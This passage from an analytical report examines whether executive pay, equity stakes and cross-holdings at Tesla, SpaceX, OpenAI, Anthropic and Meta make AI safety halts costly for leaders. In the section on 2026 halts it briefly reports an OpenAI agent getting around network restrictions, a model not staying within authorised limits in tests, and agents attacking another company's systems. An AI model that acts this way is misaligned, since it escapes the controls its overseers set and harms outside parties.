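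Glass Lewis objected above all to the award's size and to dilution. Adding 423.7 million shares to the 3,325 million then outstanding would reduce everyone else's share of the company by 11.3%. Tesla's own estimate of the award's value, $87.8 billion, was almost ten times the combined 2024 pay of the chief executives of 469 large American companies. (One of the adviser's numbers looks wrong. It put Musk's possible gain from the first tranche alone at over $100 billion, but those shares would be worth only about $80 billion even if Tesla reached the last market-value step.)

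The adviser also thought the early targets were too easy for such a large reward. Tesla's value had to grow by 6.9% a year from June 2025 to meet the first target and by 23.6% a year to meet the last. Shareholders in eight of the largest American companies had earned an average of 31.3% a year over the previous decade, or 22.8% without Nvidia. This comparison makes the targets look easier than they are, since those companies are among the largest today partly because they grew so fast. The criticism of the first target is stronger, because growth of 6.9% a year would be unremarkable for an ordinary company.

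Glass Lewis had several other complaints:

- Musk could end up with 28.8% of the votes.
- Nothing in the award required him to spend more of his time on Tesla.
- Directors could excuse some missed product targets after events outside the company's control.
- He had to plan for a successor only to earn the last two tranches, although a chief executive should do that anyway.

SOC Investment Group, which works with union-affiliated pension funds, organised a letter against the award. The New York City comptroller, the American Federation of Teachers and officials from seven states, including Massachusetts and Colorado, signed it. They called many of the targets vague and easy, and complained that Tesla was paying record sums for a part-time chief executive. They also warned that Musk's pledged shares exposed other shareholders to the risk of margin calls.

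Florida's state pension board and the investment firm Baron Capital supported the award in statements that Tesla collected on a campaign page, *Third-Party Commentary*. Baron stressed that shareholders would benefit before Musk did. Robert Miller, a law professor quoted there, calculated that Musk would receive about $1 trillion for creating $7 trillion of new value, or 14% of it, and saw "no real downside for the shareholders". Like the directors' similar argument, this one is more convincing for the later tranches than for the first.

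Tesla's board presented the vote as a decision about Musk's future as CEO as well as his pay. "Do you want to retain Elon as Tesla's CEO", Tesla asked shareholders in its letter of 27 October. Investors who wanted Musk to stay but thought the award was badly designed could not express both views in their vote.

### Whether Musk's own shares decided it

Tesla counted Musk's own shares in the 2025 vote on his award. It applied only the Nasdaq rule, which excludes no shareholders, whereas in 2018 and 2024 it had sought a majority of the votes not held by Musk or his brother Kimbal. In a 2023 Glass Lewis survey, almost three-quarters of investors said an executive with a large stake should not vote on their own award, and 93% said so for cases where the executive's votes could affect the result.

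Musk's own votes almost certainly did not change the result. He had about 509 million, including those from the interim award. If every shareholder voted and exactly 75% of votes were in favour, the award received 2,494 million votes, of which 1,985 million came from other shareholders, or 70% of the 2,816 million shares Musk did not control. At that level of support, his votes could have changed the result only if shareholders had voted fewer than about 1,020 million shares in total, less than a third of the company's shares.

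The same calculation gives a very different answer at Oracle.

### Oracle's November 2026 say-on-pay vote

Oracle's shareholders voted on $884.1 million of pay for its two chief executives and $131 million for Ellison. The company valued Clay Magouyrk's pay for the year at $627.5 million, far more than the $250 million of options described earlier, so the total presumably includes other awards or a higher valuation of the same options. Oracle's *Annual meeting of stockholders* gives the meeting date as 18 November 2026. Protos reported the count from the company's SEC filing.

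| | For | Against | Share against |
|---|---|---|---|
| All votes | 1,499.1 million | 851.4 million | 36.2% |
| Ellison | 1,158.4 million | 0 | 0% |
| Everyone else | 340.7 million | 851.4 million | 71.4% |

Support was 63.7% if the total includes the 3.45 million abstentions. The last row assumes Ellison voted every share he beneficially owned. If a few million of those were unexercised options, which carry no votes, the 71.4% would barely change.

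A year earlier, Oracle (2025) had reported 1,922.9 million votes in favour and 423.8 million against. If Ellison cast the same number of votes then, about 36% of the other votes were against, and opposition among other shareholders roughly doubled by 2026. The 2026 vote was the first to cover the large awards that Magouyrk and Mike Sicilia received in September 2025, when they became chief executives. But Oracle's shares had fallen 41% in 2026, and some investors may have voted against for that reason.

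The vote was advisory, so the board could have paid all three men even after a defeat. Protos incorrectly wrote that defeat would have cost Ellison his $131 million.

### Arm's proposed award

Before Arm's meeting of 9 September 2026, ISS and Glass Lewis opposed the award of about $800 million for Rene Haas. Glass Lewis called it excessive. ISS argued that such plans are rare in Britain, where Arm is based, and can produce enormous payouts without proven benefits, according to TechSpot's *Arm faces shareholder backlash over CEO Rene Haas' "excessive" $800 million pay* (2026). Arm replied that American-style pay was appropriate because its shares trade on Nasdaq, Haas lives in California and many of its rivals are American.

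The Japanese investment company SoftBank owned 86.4% of Arm, so it could approve the award even if every other shareholder voted against it. Haas sits on SoftBank's board and runs one of its businesses part-time. ISS recommended voting against re-electing him and Arm's chairman, Masayoshi Son, as directors because it thought the board was not independent enough.

### *Tornetta v. Musk*

When a vote fails to stop an award, shareholders can still sue. The best-known case, over Musk's 2018 Tesla options, took seven and a half years.

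Tesla's shareholders approved the award in March 2018, with 73% of the votes not held by Musk or his brother cast in favor. That June a shareholder sued, arguing that Musk had used his control of Tesla to get excessive pay. Musk had only 21.9% of the votes, but the trial judge, Kathaleen McCormick, found that he had controlled this particular deal. He set the pace of the talks, and there was no evidence that the directors had bargained with him over the award's size.

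Because of that finding, the directors had to prove that the award was entirely fair to Tesla, and McCormick ruled that they had failed. The shareholder vote did not help their case, because Tesla had not told shareholders about some directors' conflicts of interest or the flaws in the negotiations. On 30 January 2024 she rescinded the award, cancelling it to return both sides to where they had started.

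Tesla met the last of the award's targets by January 2023, a year before the ruling. If the award had made Musk less willing to halt something dangerous during the five years it took to meet them, the ruling would have come too late to prevent that.

Tesla then asked shareholders to vote again on the cancelled award and sent them a copy of McCormick's opinion. About 72% of the votes outside the Musk family supported the award in June 2024. McCormick refused to change her decision that December. Stites & Harbison's *Second Time's No Charm* explains part of her reasoning: a controlling shareholder can retaliate against the company or bypass its board, so a vote alone cannot cure an unfair deal with that shareholder.

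The Supreme Court of Delaware's *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2025) restored the award on 19 December 2025. The judges held that rescission was the wrong remedy because it could not return both sides to their original positions. Musk had already worked for almost six years to meet the targets, and the rise in the value of his existing shares did not count as payment for that work, as Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Supreme Court* (2025) explains. (McCormick's separate argument, that those shares already gave him enough incentive, is about whether Tesla needed the award in the first place.)

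The shareholder who sued received $1 because he had not shown he was entitled to any other remedy. The court cut his lawyers' fee from $345 million to four times their normal charges plus expenses, according to Bell, Kristy and Grasso in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Rescission*.

The judges restored the award on the narrowest of three ways to decide the appeal, according to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk's Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025), and did not rule on whether the award was fair or whether the second vote had approved it. The decision therefore does not prove that the directors negotiated the award well. But it does make old awards harder to challenge, because a court may have no practical way to undo the bargain once an executive has done the work. By that reasoning, shareholders would do better to sue over the 2025 award soon, before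 Musk earns any of it.

### Suing Tesla in Texas

Shareholders suing over Tesla's 2025 award would face a new ownership requirement. Tesla moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, after Musk called for the move in response to McCormick's ruling. In May 2025, after a change in Texas law, the board adopted a bylaw that requires shareholders to own at least 3% of Tesla's shares to bring a derivative suit, a suit on the company's behalf. *Tornetta* was a derivative suit because Delaware treats overpaying an executive as a harm to the company. According to Meridian, any such suit over the 2025 award would fall under Texas law.

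Tesla was worth about $1.4 trillion in October 2026, so a 3% stake was worth about $42 billion. In Glass Lewis's October 2025 list of the largest shareholders, only Musk, Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street owned at least 3%. Smaller investors can combine their holdings, but even the Norwegian sovereign wealth fund's manager, with 1.12%, would need partners holding another 1.88% to reach 3%.

Musk's award also raised the threshold for shareholders to sue. Because Tesla counts his unearned shares as outstanding, a group needs 12.7 million more shares than it would without them. At October 2026 prices, those extra shares are worth nearly $5 billion.

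Companies can fairly argue for some limit on shareholder suits, because a shareholder with a tiny stake can start a case that costs the company a great deal to defend, even if most shareholders supported the decision. But the 3% rule excludes strong cases along with weak ones, and the investors large enough to meet it alone may not be the ones who object. Glass Lewis supported a proposal to repeal the threshold. Shareholders rejected proposals to limit Tesla's use of Texas law at the same meeting where they approved Musk's award.

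### What advisers now accept

ISS's acceptance of stock that depends only on time could make halts cheaper, though that was not the purpose of the change. A&O Shearman lists three schedules that qualify:

- vesting over at least five years
- vesting over four years, after which the executive must keep at least 75% of the after-tax shares for another year
- vesting over three years, followed by a similar two-year holding requirement

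An executive with this kind of stock still loses money if a halt lowers the share price, but does not also lose shares by missing a product or revenue target. Glass Lewis has also moved toward this kind of stock, with a minimum of three years' vesting and a holding period afterwards.

Investors wanted the change for other reasons. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, has long argued that performance targets can be too complex and that boards often adjust them part-way through. It also worries that executives will leave once they expect to miss a target. Boards now have more freedom to drop growth targets, but few companies changed their awards in 2026.

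If the SEC stops requiring companies to discuss risky pay policies, as it proposed in November 2026, shareholders will have to ask for themselves whether an award might discourage a safety halt.

### Did anyone object on safety grounds?

Glass Lewis came closest to raising the question of a safety halt when it warned of "potentially perverse incentives" from the product targets in Musk's award, but it was concerned that Tesla might chase sales at the expense of profit. The same report lists product safety among the issues that matter financially to carmakers, but its analysis of the award does not discuss whether Musk might delay stopping an unsafe robot or robotaxi to reach a target.

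The SOC letter's stated concerns were dilution, easy targets, the directors' independence and Musk's divided attention. At Arm, the advisers reportedly objected to the award's size, its unproven benefits and the board's independence. The closest thing to a safety condition on Tesla's 2025 ballot was a shareholder proposal to consider linking executive pay to sustainability measures. Glass Lewis opposed it, and it failed.

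Some of the critics' demands could make a halt more expensive for Musk. A smaller award would reduce the amount he could lose, but harder targets with the same deadline would make a one-year halt more likely to cost him a tranche, because he would have less time to make up the delay. A rule requiring him to concentrate on Tesla would not protect his pay if he halted work there.

Proxy advisers and pension officials focus on shareholders because advisers work for investors and pension officials have to protect their members' savings. Big investors also have a financial reason to care about halts. An index fund owns shares in most large companies, so if one company's AI system did enormous damage to other companies, the fund would lose money on those too. Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street together held about 17% of Tesla before the 2025 vote, slightly more than Musk.

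## Chief executives without equity and founders who pledge theirs away

If owning stock makes a halt expensive for the person who orders it, one remedy would be a leader who owns none. The argument is that such a leader could put the company's mission before its profits because they would lose no money if the share price fell. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is the main example. Founders can also reduce their stakes by giving shares away, as Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to do.

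Both parts of the loss formula used earlier are close to zero for Altman. He owns no OpenAI shares directly and has no publicly known stock award. His salary is about $76,000 a year, according to NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?*, so losing his job over an unpopular halt wouldn't cost him much money either.

But stock also gives a leader a financial reason to stop once the accident risk passes the break-even point. Someone with no shares has little financial reason to stop or continue, whatever the risk, so the decision depends on other motives. Even a mild worry about safety or a mild wish to beat a rival might be enough to settle it.

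### What Altman has said about his stake

In May 2023 Altman testified to a US Senate subcommittee that he had no equity in OpenAI and earned enough to cover his health insurance. He owned no equity directly, but he had a small indirect interest through an old investment by Y Combinator, the start-up investor he once ran. He described this interest to Vanity Fair in September 2026 as a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure", as Dina (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*.

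In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was discussing a 7% stake for Sam Altman, who told staff that he had no current plans to take a giant one. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit with a stated public purpose, and Altman received no shares. Celebrity Net Worth's *Why Does Everyone EXCEPT Sam Altman Own Equity In OpenAI?* describes a leaked table of OpenAI's owners from spring 2026 that lists his stake as "TBD". The site treats this as zero, but "to be determined" could also mean that OpenAI was still considering a grant.

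A leader who expects shares later already has something to lose. OpenAI raised money in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*. At that valuation, a 7% stake would be worth about $88 billion. If Altman thought he had a one-in-ten chance of getting that much, his expected gain would be nearly $9 billion, or about a third of what Dario Amodei's Anthropic stake was worth at the end of that month. Nothing Altman has said suggests that he expects this. Expecting a grant could also encourage a halt, because if the board fixed the grant's value in dollars, a halt that lowered the valuation beforehand would get him more shares.

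By autumn 2026 Altman regretted turning equity down. He told Vanity Fair it had been a "big trust-destroying thing", because most people don't think about the world that way. Later, at The New York Times' DealBook Summit, he said he should have listened to his co-founder Greg Brockman, who had urged him to take shares. His regret doesn't seem to be about money, since he also said there was no more "stuff" he wanted. When the Vanity Fair interviewer asked if he did the job for power, Altman replied that this "would be closer to true", and talked about having the most interesting and impactful job in the world and leaving a mark. A leader with those motives could have strong reasons to avoid a halt even without owning any shares.

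In the same interview, Altman promised that OpenAI would put its mission first after going public, even if the stock fell a lot, and said it was ready to grow revenue more slowly than it could. Nobody can test the promise about the stock yet, because he has ruled out a listing before 2027. OpenAI has confidentially filed a draft prospectus, which it must publish at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. Investors should then get a formal account of Altman's interests, including his outside investments, which *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks* (Chang, 2026) identifies as a possible source of conflicts.

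### How Anthropic pays the Amodeis

Anthropic pays its leaders mostly in stock. Financial Express gives these figures for 2025 from the company's prospectus:

| | Dario Amodei, chief executive | Daniela Amodei, president |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $0.65 million | $0.65 million |
| Restricted stock units | $9.26 million | $9.26 million |
| Stock options | $4.03 million | $4.03 million |
| Other, mainly security and a share buyback | $4.01 million | $2.46 million |
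| Total | $17.96 million | $16.41 million |

The restricted stock units vest in quarterly instalments that began in February 2026. The options vested monthly during 2025. Financial Express mentions no targets for AI revenue, new models or market value. The units' only other condition was that the registration statement for Anthropic's public offering had to take effect. Until November 2026, a halt that postponed the offering would also have postponed the vesting. A halt now could make the units less valuable but would not stop them from vesting.

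These awards barely affect how much Dario Amodei would lose. The units that Anthropic valued at $9.26 million were worth about $183 million at the closing price on 30 November 2026, but all the units he received in 2025 and 2026 equal only about 2% of his holding. If the board completely redesigned his pay, he would still have nearly the same amount at stake.

The awards matter more to hired executives such as Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer. At the end of 2025 he held 13.9 million options to buy shares at $1.30. If he still held them all on 30 November, they were worth about $1.5 billion. He is not one of the co-founders who made the giving pledge.

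Anthropic also bans its executives from pledging shares as collateral, so they can't face margin calls on its stock. If the board dismissed either Amodei without cause, they would get two years' salary and another 12 months of vesting. This would slightly reduce their financial loss if they were dismissed over a halt.

### Whether the 80% pledge makes a halt cheaper

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each promised to give 80% of their equity in the company to philanthropic causes. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei explained the pledge as a response to extreme concentration of wealth, so it would be unfair to judge it as a safety measure, though it could still change how much a halt would cost him.

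The pledge does not bind the founders. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that Anthropic's prospectus calls the promises "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The timing, amounts and recipients remain undecided. A lock-up restricting sales after the offering could also last until November 2027 for some of the founders' shares. The founders still own almost everything they have promised to give.

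Giving the shares away would not end the founders' control either. Sataua (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that a founder keeps a say over the share that carries 50.1% of the votes as long as they hold at least 2% of the Class A stock they had at the offering. For Amodei, that would be fewer than 5 million shares. He also still votes the shares he has already donated, under proxy agreements.

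The pledge's effect on his willingness to halt depends on how much he cares about the recipients. A 25% fall in the share price would cost him about $6.3 billion, $1.3 billion from the part he plans to keep and about $5 billion from the part he has pledged. If he didn't care about the recipients' losses, the pledge would cut his own loss by four-fifths. It would not change the break-even accident risk, though, because that doesn't depend on the size of the stake. The pledge would help only by making money less important compared with his conscience or his reputation. Most people would find it easier to do the right thing if it cost them $1.3 billion rather than $6.3 billion, although both sums are very large.

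If he does care about the recipients, he may want a high share price even more than before, much as Musk wants money for a Mars colony. Suppose a charity could save a life for every $5,000, at any scale. The $5 billion loss would then mean a million fewer lives saved, and a founder who believed this might feel morally obliged to protect the share price.

The same concern for strangers should make a founder count the harm an accident would do to them. In the earlier example, counting that harm lowered the risk at which a halt became worthwhile from 20% to about 3%. A generous founder who put the risk at 10% should therefore be more willing to halt than a selfish one. But if the founder thought the risk was 1%, the donations lost to a halt could look like the bigger harm.

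Anthropic's Daniela Amodei told the Associated Press in May 2026 that she expected the company's success to lead to more philanthropic support for disease research, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*.

Anthropic has also created something close to a milestone award for charity. It put 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund, and the board may add another 2% each time Anthropic's value rises by 50% above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the $83 offering price, in which case the next step is $124.50 a share, according to Canelakes. The 2% would be worth about $42 billion at that price. On 3 December the shares reached $122.18, less than 2% below it. A halt that investors disliked at that point could have delayed the donation, although the board doesn't have to make it.

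Many employees have a similar interest in the share price. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a programme in which the company matches the shares they pledge to charity, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Longer-serving staff get three matching shares for each one they pledge, so a $10 fall in the share price would reduce the value of their gift by $40 for each share pledged.

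### What the companies did in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all held back AI work in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, describes a two-week pause in some training and a hold on its largest planned run until 28 August. The company stopped more training in September after an agent got around its network restrictions. Reuters then relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

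Anthropic announced in August that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, and in November it delayed its next model. ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg had cited a delay to Meta's Muse model over safety and security concerns, while implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

| Company | Chief executive's stake | What it held back | Other differences |
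|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Almost none | Several kinds of training; one release | Privately owned; its agents had attacked another company's systems in July |
| Anthropic | Large, with 80% pledged | Some higher-risk training; its next model | Went public in November; almost all its revenue comes from AI |
| Meta | Nearly all of Zuckerberg's wealth | One model | Has a large advertising business; Zuckerberg controls the votes |

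Three companies are too few to show that leaders without equity are more willing to halt work, since almost any difference between the companies could explain the pattern. OpenAI, whose chief executive has almost no stake, seems to have stopped the most work, but it had also had an alarming incident, after which any company might have paused. We also see only the halts that leaders ordered, so a company that had little to stop because it made few dangerous models would look the same from outside as one that ignored the danger.

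Altman's record is more informative than the comparison between companies. He had no direct stake in May 2024, when Jan Leike, a safety leader who had just left OpenAI, complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He still had none in 2026, when the company paused training. His equity did not change, so it can't explain why OpenAI became more willing to stop. Large stakes didn't prevent Amodei and Zuckerberg from ordering halts, though perhaps they would have ordered longer ones if they had owned less.

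Equity also does not easily explain Anthropic's attitude to slowing down alone. In September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to pace their progress, beginning with outside evaluators inside each company. After a close reading of the prospectus, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company will accept the evaluators on its own but wants the other measures to apply across the industry. He also reports the company's claim that it will lose to rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI. However, CBS News reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that Anthropic acknowledges new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

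Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Anthropic warned investors its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less careful competitors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a draft seen by Reuters also warned that decisions by Anthropic's leaders might conflict with the company's financial interests. Anthropic delayed its next model only a month after publishing the prospectus, so its reluctance to slow down unilaterally evidently didn't rule out a short halt.

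A leader with no shares could also be reluctant to halt, because a halt removes less of the danger if a rival would build the same dangerous system anyway. To show that Amodei's stake influenced his position, we would need to know what he would have proposed without it.

### Pressure from staff and investors

OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 shows how much financial pressure can remain when the chief executive has no stake. The board dismissed Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him. Its directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, an arrangement meant to let them act against the company's financial interests. Altman returned as chief executive five days later, after a campaign by Microsoft, venture capital investors and OpenAI staff, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

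Staff stood to make a great deal of money from a planned sale of their shares to investors, which valued the company at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. The directors could legally ignore the share price, but they needed staff to run the company.

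The money was probably not the only reason for the revolt, since many employees were loyal to Altman and the board had explained its decision badly. The dismissal was also not a safety halt, so we can't infer from it how staff would react if directors showed them evidence of a specific danger. They might support a pause, especially if they expected to keep their jobs and shares.

OpenAI's employees have far more to lose now. According to the leaked ownership table, current and former staff hold about $165 billion in equity, so a 25% fall in the company's value would cost them about $41 billion. In June 2026 OpenAI was planning another sale of employees' shares, according to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*. A halt just before such a sale could be particularly unpopular with anyone counting on the cash. Brockman, one of Altman's closest colleagues,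 had a stake worth nearly $30 billion earlier in the year, so he would lose more from a 25% fall than Amodei would.

Employees may have formal power at Anthropic as well. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors. If he is right, trustees who wanted to impose a halt might have to persuade people whose savings depend on the share price.

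Even a chief executive with no shares has to find the money to pay suppliers and lenders. According to Yeni Şafak, Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion since late 2025 to renting chips and servers, nearly 13 years of revenue at its pace in the first half of 2026. It owes that money even if business is bad. A short training delay might not affect its ability to pay, but a long halt to sales would.

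## Leaders with stakes in competing AI companies

Some leaders own part of a second company that a halt would also affect. Elon Musk runs both Tesla and SpaceX, which has owned the AI developer xAI since February 2026. Sam Altman owns almost none of OpenAI but has invested in companies that sell to it. A second stake can lower or raise the financial cost of a halt to the leader, depending on whether the second company gains or loses business as a result.

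### A worked example

Suppose a leader owns 10% of company A, which is worth $200 billion, and 20% of company B, which is worth $100 billion. Each stake is worth $20 billion. If company A halts and loses 20% of its value, the leader loses $4 billion.

If customers and engineers leave A for B, and B's value rises by $10 billion, the leader gets $2 billion back. But investors might take the halt as a sign of trouble for the whole industry. If B's value fell by $10 billion, the leader would lose another $2 billion.

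| | Business moves to B | The whole sector falls |
|---|---|---|
| Stake in A after the halt | $16 billion | $16 billion |
| Stake in B after the halt | $22 billion | $18 billion |
| Leader's total loss | $2 billion | $6 billion |
| Accident risk above which a halt pays, if an accident would ruin only A | 10% | 30% |
| The same, if an accident would ruin both companies | 5% | 15% |

With no stake in B, the threshold would be 20%, as in the earlier break-even example.

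The ratio of the leader's two stakes determines how much of A's lost value B must capture for the leader to break even. If the leader owns 10% of A and 20% of B, that share is half. If B captured more than half, the leader would profit from the halt.

If A halts and its engineers take their chips to B and continue the same dangerous work, the leader loses less money but the danger remains. A leader could even claim a safety problem at A mainly to help B, while A's other shareholders lost $36 billion.

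### Musk's stakes in Tesla and SpaceX

Musk's holdings are close to those in the example. He owns nearly a fifth of Tesla, according to *Tesla, SpaceX yet to agree on mega merger* (2026), and roughly 40% of SpaceX. If Tesla halted and SpaceX gained half the value Tesla lost, his combined shares would be worth about as much as before. If SpaceX halted, he would recover only half his loss even if Tesla gained all the value SpaceX lost. His shareholdings therefore give him more reason to avoid a halt at SpaceX than at Tesla.

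His milestone awards complicate this, because each depends on only one company's results. Moving robot production from Tesla to SpaceX could cost him a Tesla tranche, and it would hardly improve his chance of meeting his SpaceX targets because they are so distant.

Half of Tesla's lost value is unlikely to move to SpaceX, at least through customers, since SpaceX doesn't offer driverless taxis. Chips and engineers move more easily. In June 2024 Lora Kolodny of CNBC reported on Nvidia emails showing that Musk had sent 12,000 AI chips meant for Tesla to X, his social media company, which was working closely with xAI. In exchange, Tesla was to receive chips from X's later orders. Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to switch the chips on, so they would have sat in a warehouse. That may well be true, and a halt at one company would likewise leave it with idle chips that the other could use.

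Tesla's other shareholders would recover much less. In January 2026, Tesla agreed to invest about $2 billion in xAI, and that investment became SpaceX shares after the takeover. At the values used in the takeover, those shares made up less than 0.2% of SpaceX. If a Tesla halt added $10 billion to SpaceX's value, Tesla would gain less than $20 million from its stake, while Musk would gain about $4 billion from his.

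The two companies also trade with each other. SpaceX bought $144 million of goods and services from Tesla in 2025, up from $4 million in 2024, according to Electrek's *SpaceX S-1 reveals Tesla’s Terafab deal is far from done* (2026). Those purchases are tiny next to Tesla's annual revenue of roughly $100 billion, but the companies plan to do much more business together. Tesla is building a solar factory that would supply panels for SpaceX's data centres in orbit, according to The Star's *SpaceX reveals Musk company links* (2026). They are also working together on Terafab, a planned chip factory, and Macrohard, an AI software project.

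When SpaceX updated its prospectus in June 2026, Tesla and SpaceX had not agreed on the financial terms of either project, who would own the intellectual property, or how long they would collaborate. It is therefore unclear who would get Tesla's share of Terafab's chips if Tesla stopped making robots for safety reasons. If SpaceX got the chips cheaply, Musk would gain at the expense of Tesla's other shareholders.

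At least one other SpaceX director, Antonio Gracias, has a second interest through Valor Equity Partners, the investment firm he founded. SpaceX has more than $20 billion of AI equipment lease obligations involving the firm. A short halt might not affect the lease payments, but a long one could make SpaceX less able to pay and less likely to lease more equipment.

### The lawsuits over xAI

In spring 2024, Tesla shareholders filed three lawsuits in Delaware accusing Musk of taking AI opportunities that belonged to Tesla and using them to build xAI. According to Tesla North's *Elon Musk Scores Major Win as Delaware Court Tosses Massive Tesla Lawsuits* (2026), they also say he redirected Tesla's money and staff to xAI and X, and that the board did nothing to stop him. The lead plaintiffs are Rhode Island's public pension fund and a union pension fund from Cleveland.

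Their argument relies on the corporate opportunity doctrine, which broadly bars a director or officer from personally taking a business opportunity that the company could afford, that fits its line of business, and in which it has an interest. Tesla's shareholders could make a similar claim if Musk halted a project there and then restarted it at SpaceX.

No court has decided whether the accusations are true. On 13 April 2026 Vice Chancellor Bonnie David dismissed the cases because a Tesla bylaw requires shareholders to bring such suits in Texas. According to the law firm Fenwick, Tesla had proposed the bylaw before the shareholders sued, but it did not take effect until 13 June 2024, the day they filed the last of the three cases. The shareholders appealed in May, and in September they were still asking the Delaware Supreme Court to keep the cases in the state (Corso, 2026, *Tesla Investors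 Press Del. High Court To Keep Cases In State*).

If Tesla's shareholders lose, they will probably face the company's argument that they need 3% of its shares to sue in Texas. A&O Shearman's *Beyond DExit* (2026) reports that a federal court there has upheld the state law allowing such thresholds. The shareholders might therefore have a good claim over a halted project but no practical way to bring it.

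SpaceX's shareholders have even less protection. The company's charter lets Musk compete with it and waives its claim to certain business opportunities that he or some of its directors come across. If he halted a SpaceX project and moved the work to Tesla, SpaceX's other shareholders might have no claim. But given the size of his two stakes, he has more to gain from moving work from Tesla to SpaceX.

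### What a merger would change

On 20 October 2026, Musk called a possible merger of Tesla and SpaceX "a good idea" (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Elon Musk says Tesla-SpaceX merger would be 'a good idea'*). Denholm, Tesla's chair, said on 3 December that the two committees negotiating the merger had made progress but not reached an agreement. The combined company would be worth about $3.5 trillion.

Until Tesla and SpaceX agree on merger terms, a halt at either company could affect Musk's share of the merged company. In a merger paid for in stock, the exchange ratio sets how many shares in the merged company each side's investors receive. Because Musk owns about 40% of SpaceX and 20% of Tesla, each $100 billion that the ratio shifts from Tesla's shareholders to SpaceX's would make him about $20 billion richer. He could therefore gain from a halt that lowered Tesla's price during the talks, and lose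 from one that lowered SpaceX's. However, he would forfeit his 2025 Tesla award if the deal valued Tesla at less than $2 trillion, which gives him a reason to avoid a low Tesla price. The committees could also disregard a fall in price that they thought was temporary.

A completed merger of Tesla and SpaceX would remove the conflict between Musk's stakes, since he would own the same percentage of every project. But if the merged company kept SpaceX's voting rules, Musk would no longer answer to a board that could dismiss him, as Tesla's can now. That would make it harder for anyone else to impose a halt on Tesla's robots and cars.

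### Altman's investments in OpenAI's suppliers

Altman's outside investments are mostly in companies that do or might do business with OpenAI, rather than in direct rivals. His best-documented holding is in Reddit. The company's 2024 prospectus showed that entities linked to Altman owned 8.7% of its shares. In May 2024, Reddit agreed to give OpenAI access to its users' posts. Altman was also an early investor in the chip company Cerebras, and in January 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy more than $10 billion of computing power from it.

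He put $375 million into Helion, which is trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion. He also chaired Oklo, which is developing small nuclear reactors, until April 2025, when he stepped down so that Oklo could pursue deals with AI companies, possibly including OpenAI.

These investments could make a halt at OpenAI expensive for Altman. If he owned $1 billion of a supplier's shares and a halt cut their price by 30%, he would lose $300 million, nearly 4,000 times his annual salary.

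His loss would depend on the supplier and the type of halt. A chip company that relied on OpenAI's orders could suffer quickly, unless other AI developers bought the capacity. Reddit makes most of its money from advertising, so a pause in OpenAI's training would barely affect it. A fusion company that has yet to sell power commercially would lose little from a six-week pause, but a long slowdown could make investors doubt that AI companies will need so much electricity.

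OpenAI has handled at least one of these conflicts by keeping Altman out of the decision. When it announced the Reddit deal, it disclosed that he owned Reddit shares and said that its chief operating officer had led the partnership and its independent directors had approved it. In March 2024 its board also said it had strengthened the company's conflict-of-interest policy. Such rules work reasonably well for a contract with one supplier, but a decision to halt is harder to separate from the chief executive's job and could affect all of his AI-related investments at once.

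### Who would decide instead

American disclosure rules are mostly about transactions. Public companies must report deals worth more than $120,000 in which a director or executive has a material interest, so SpaceX has to disclose its purchases from Tesla. The rule doesn't cover a decision not to train a model, because that involves no transaction. If Tesla halted a project and sold the spare chips to SpaceX, the rule would apply only to the sale.

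Directors and executives still have a legal duty to put the company's interests ahead of their own. A board could therefore ask a leader with a conflict of interest to take no part in the decision. The table shows who would decide at each company.

| Company | Who would decide if the chief executive stepped aside | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Directors with no role or large stake at SpaceX | Investors disagree about their independence from Musk |
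| SpaceX | The rest of the board | Musk chooses most of its members and can replace them |
| OpenAI | The board; its parent's safety committee can also stop a release | Both depend on OpenAI's staff for information |

OpenAI has the clearest substitute. Under terms agreed with Delaware's attorney general in October 2025, its non-profit parent's safety committee, which does not include Altman, can halt the release of a model.

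The merger talks between Tesla and SpaceX give some idea of how well recusal works. Tesla's committee consists of Denholm, Kathleen Wilson-Thompson and Jack Hartung, while Roelof Botha and Randy Glein represent SpaceX, according to Singh's *SpaceX, Tesla set up teams of directors to negotiate possible merger*. Ira Ehrenpreis, who sits on both boards, is on neither committee. Musk complained that he could not join the talks because he was a "conflicted party", according to International Business Times Australia's *Tesla and SpaceX Weigh Historic Merger as Independent Committees Study Deal*.

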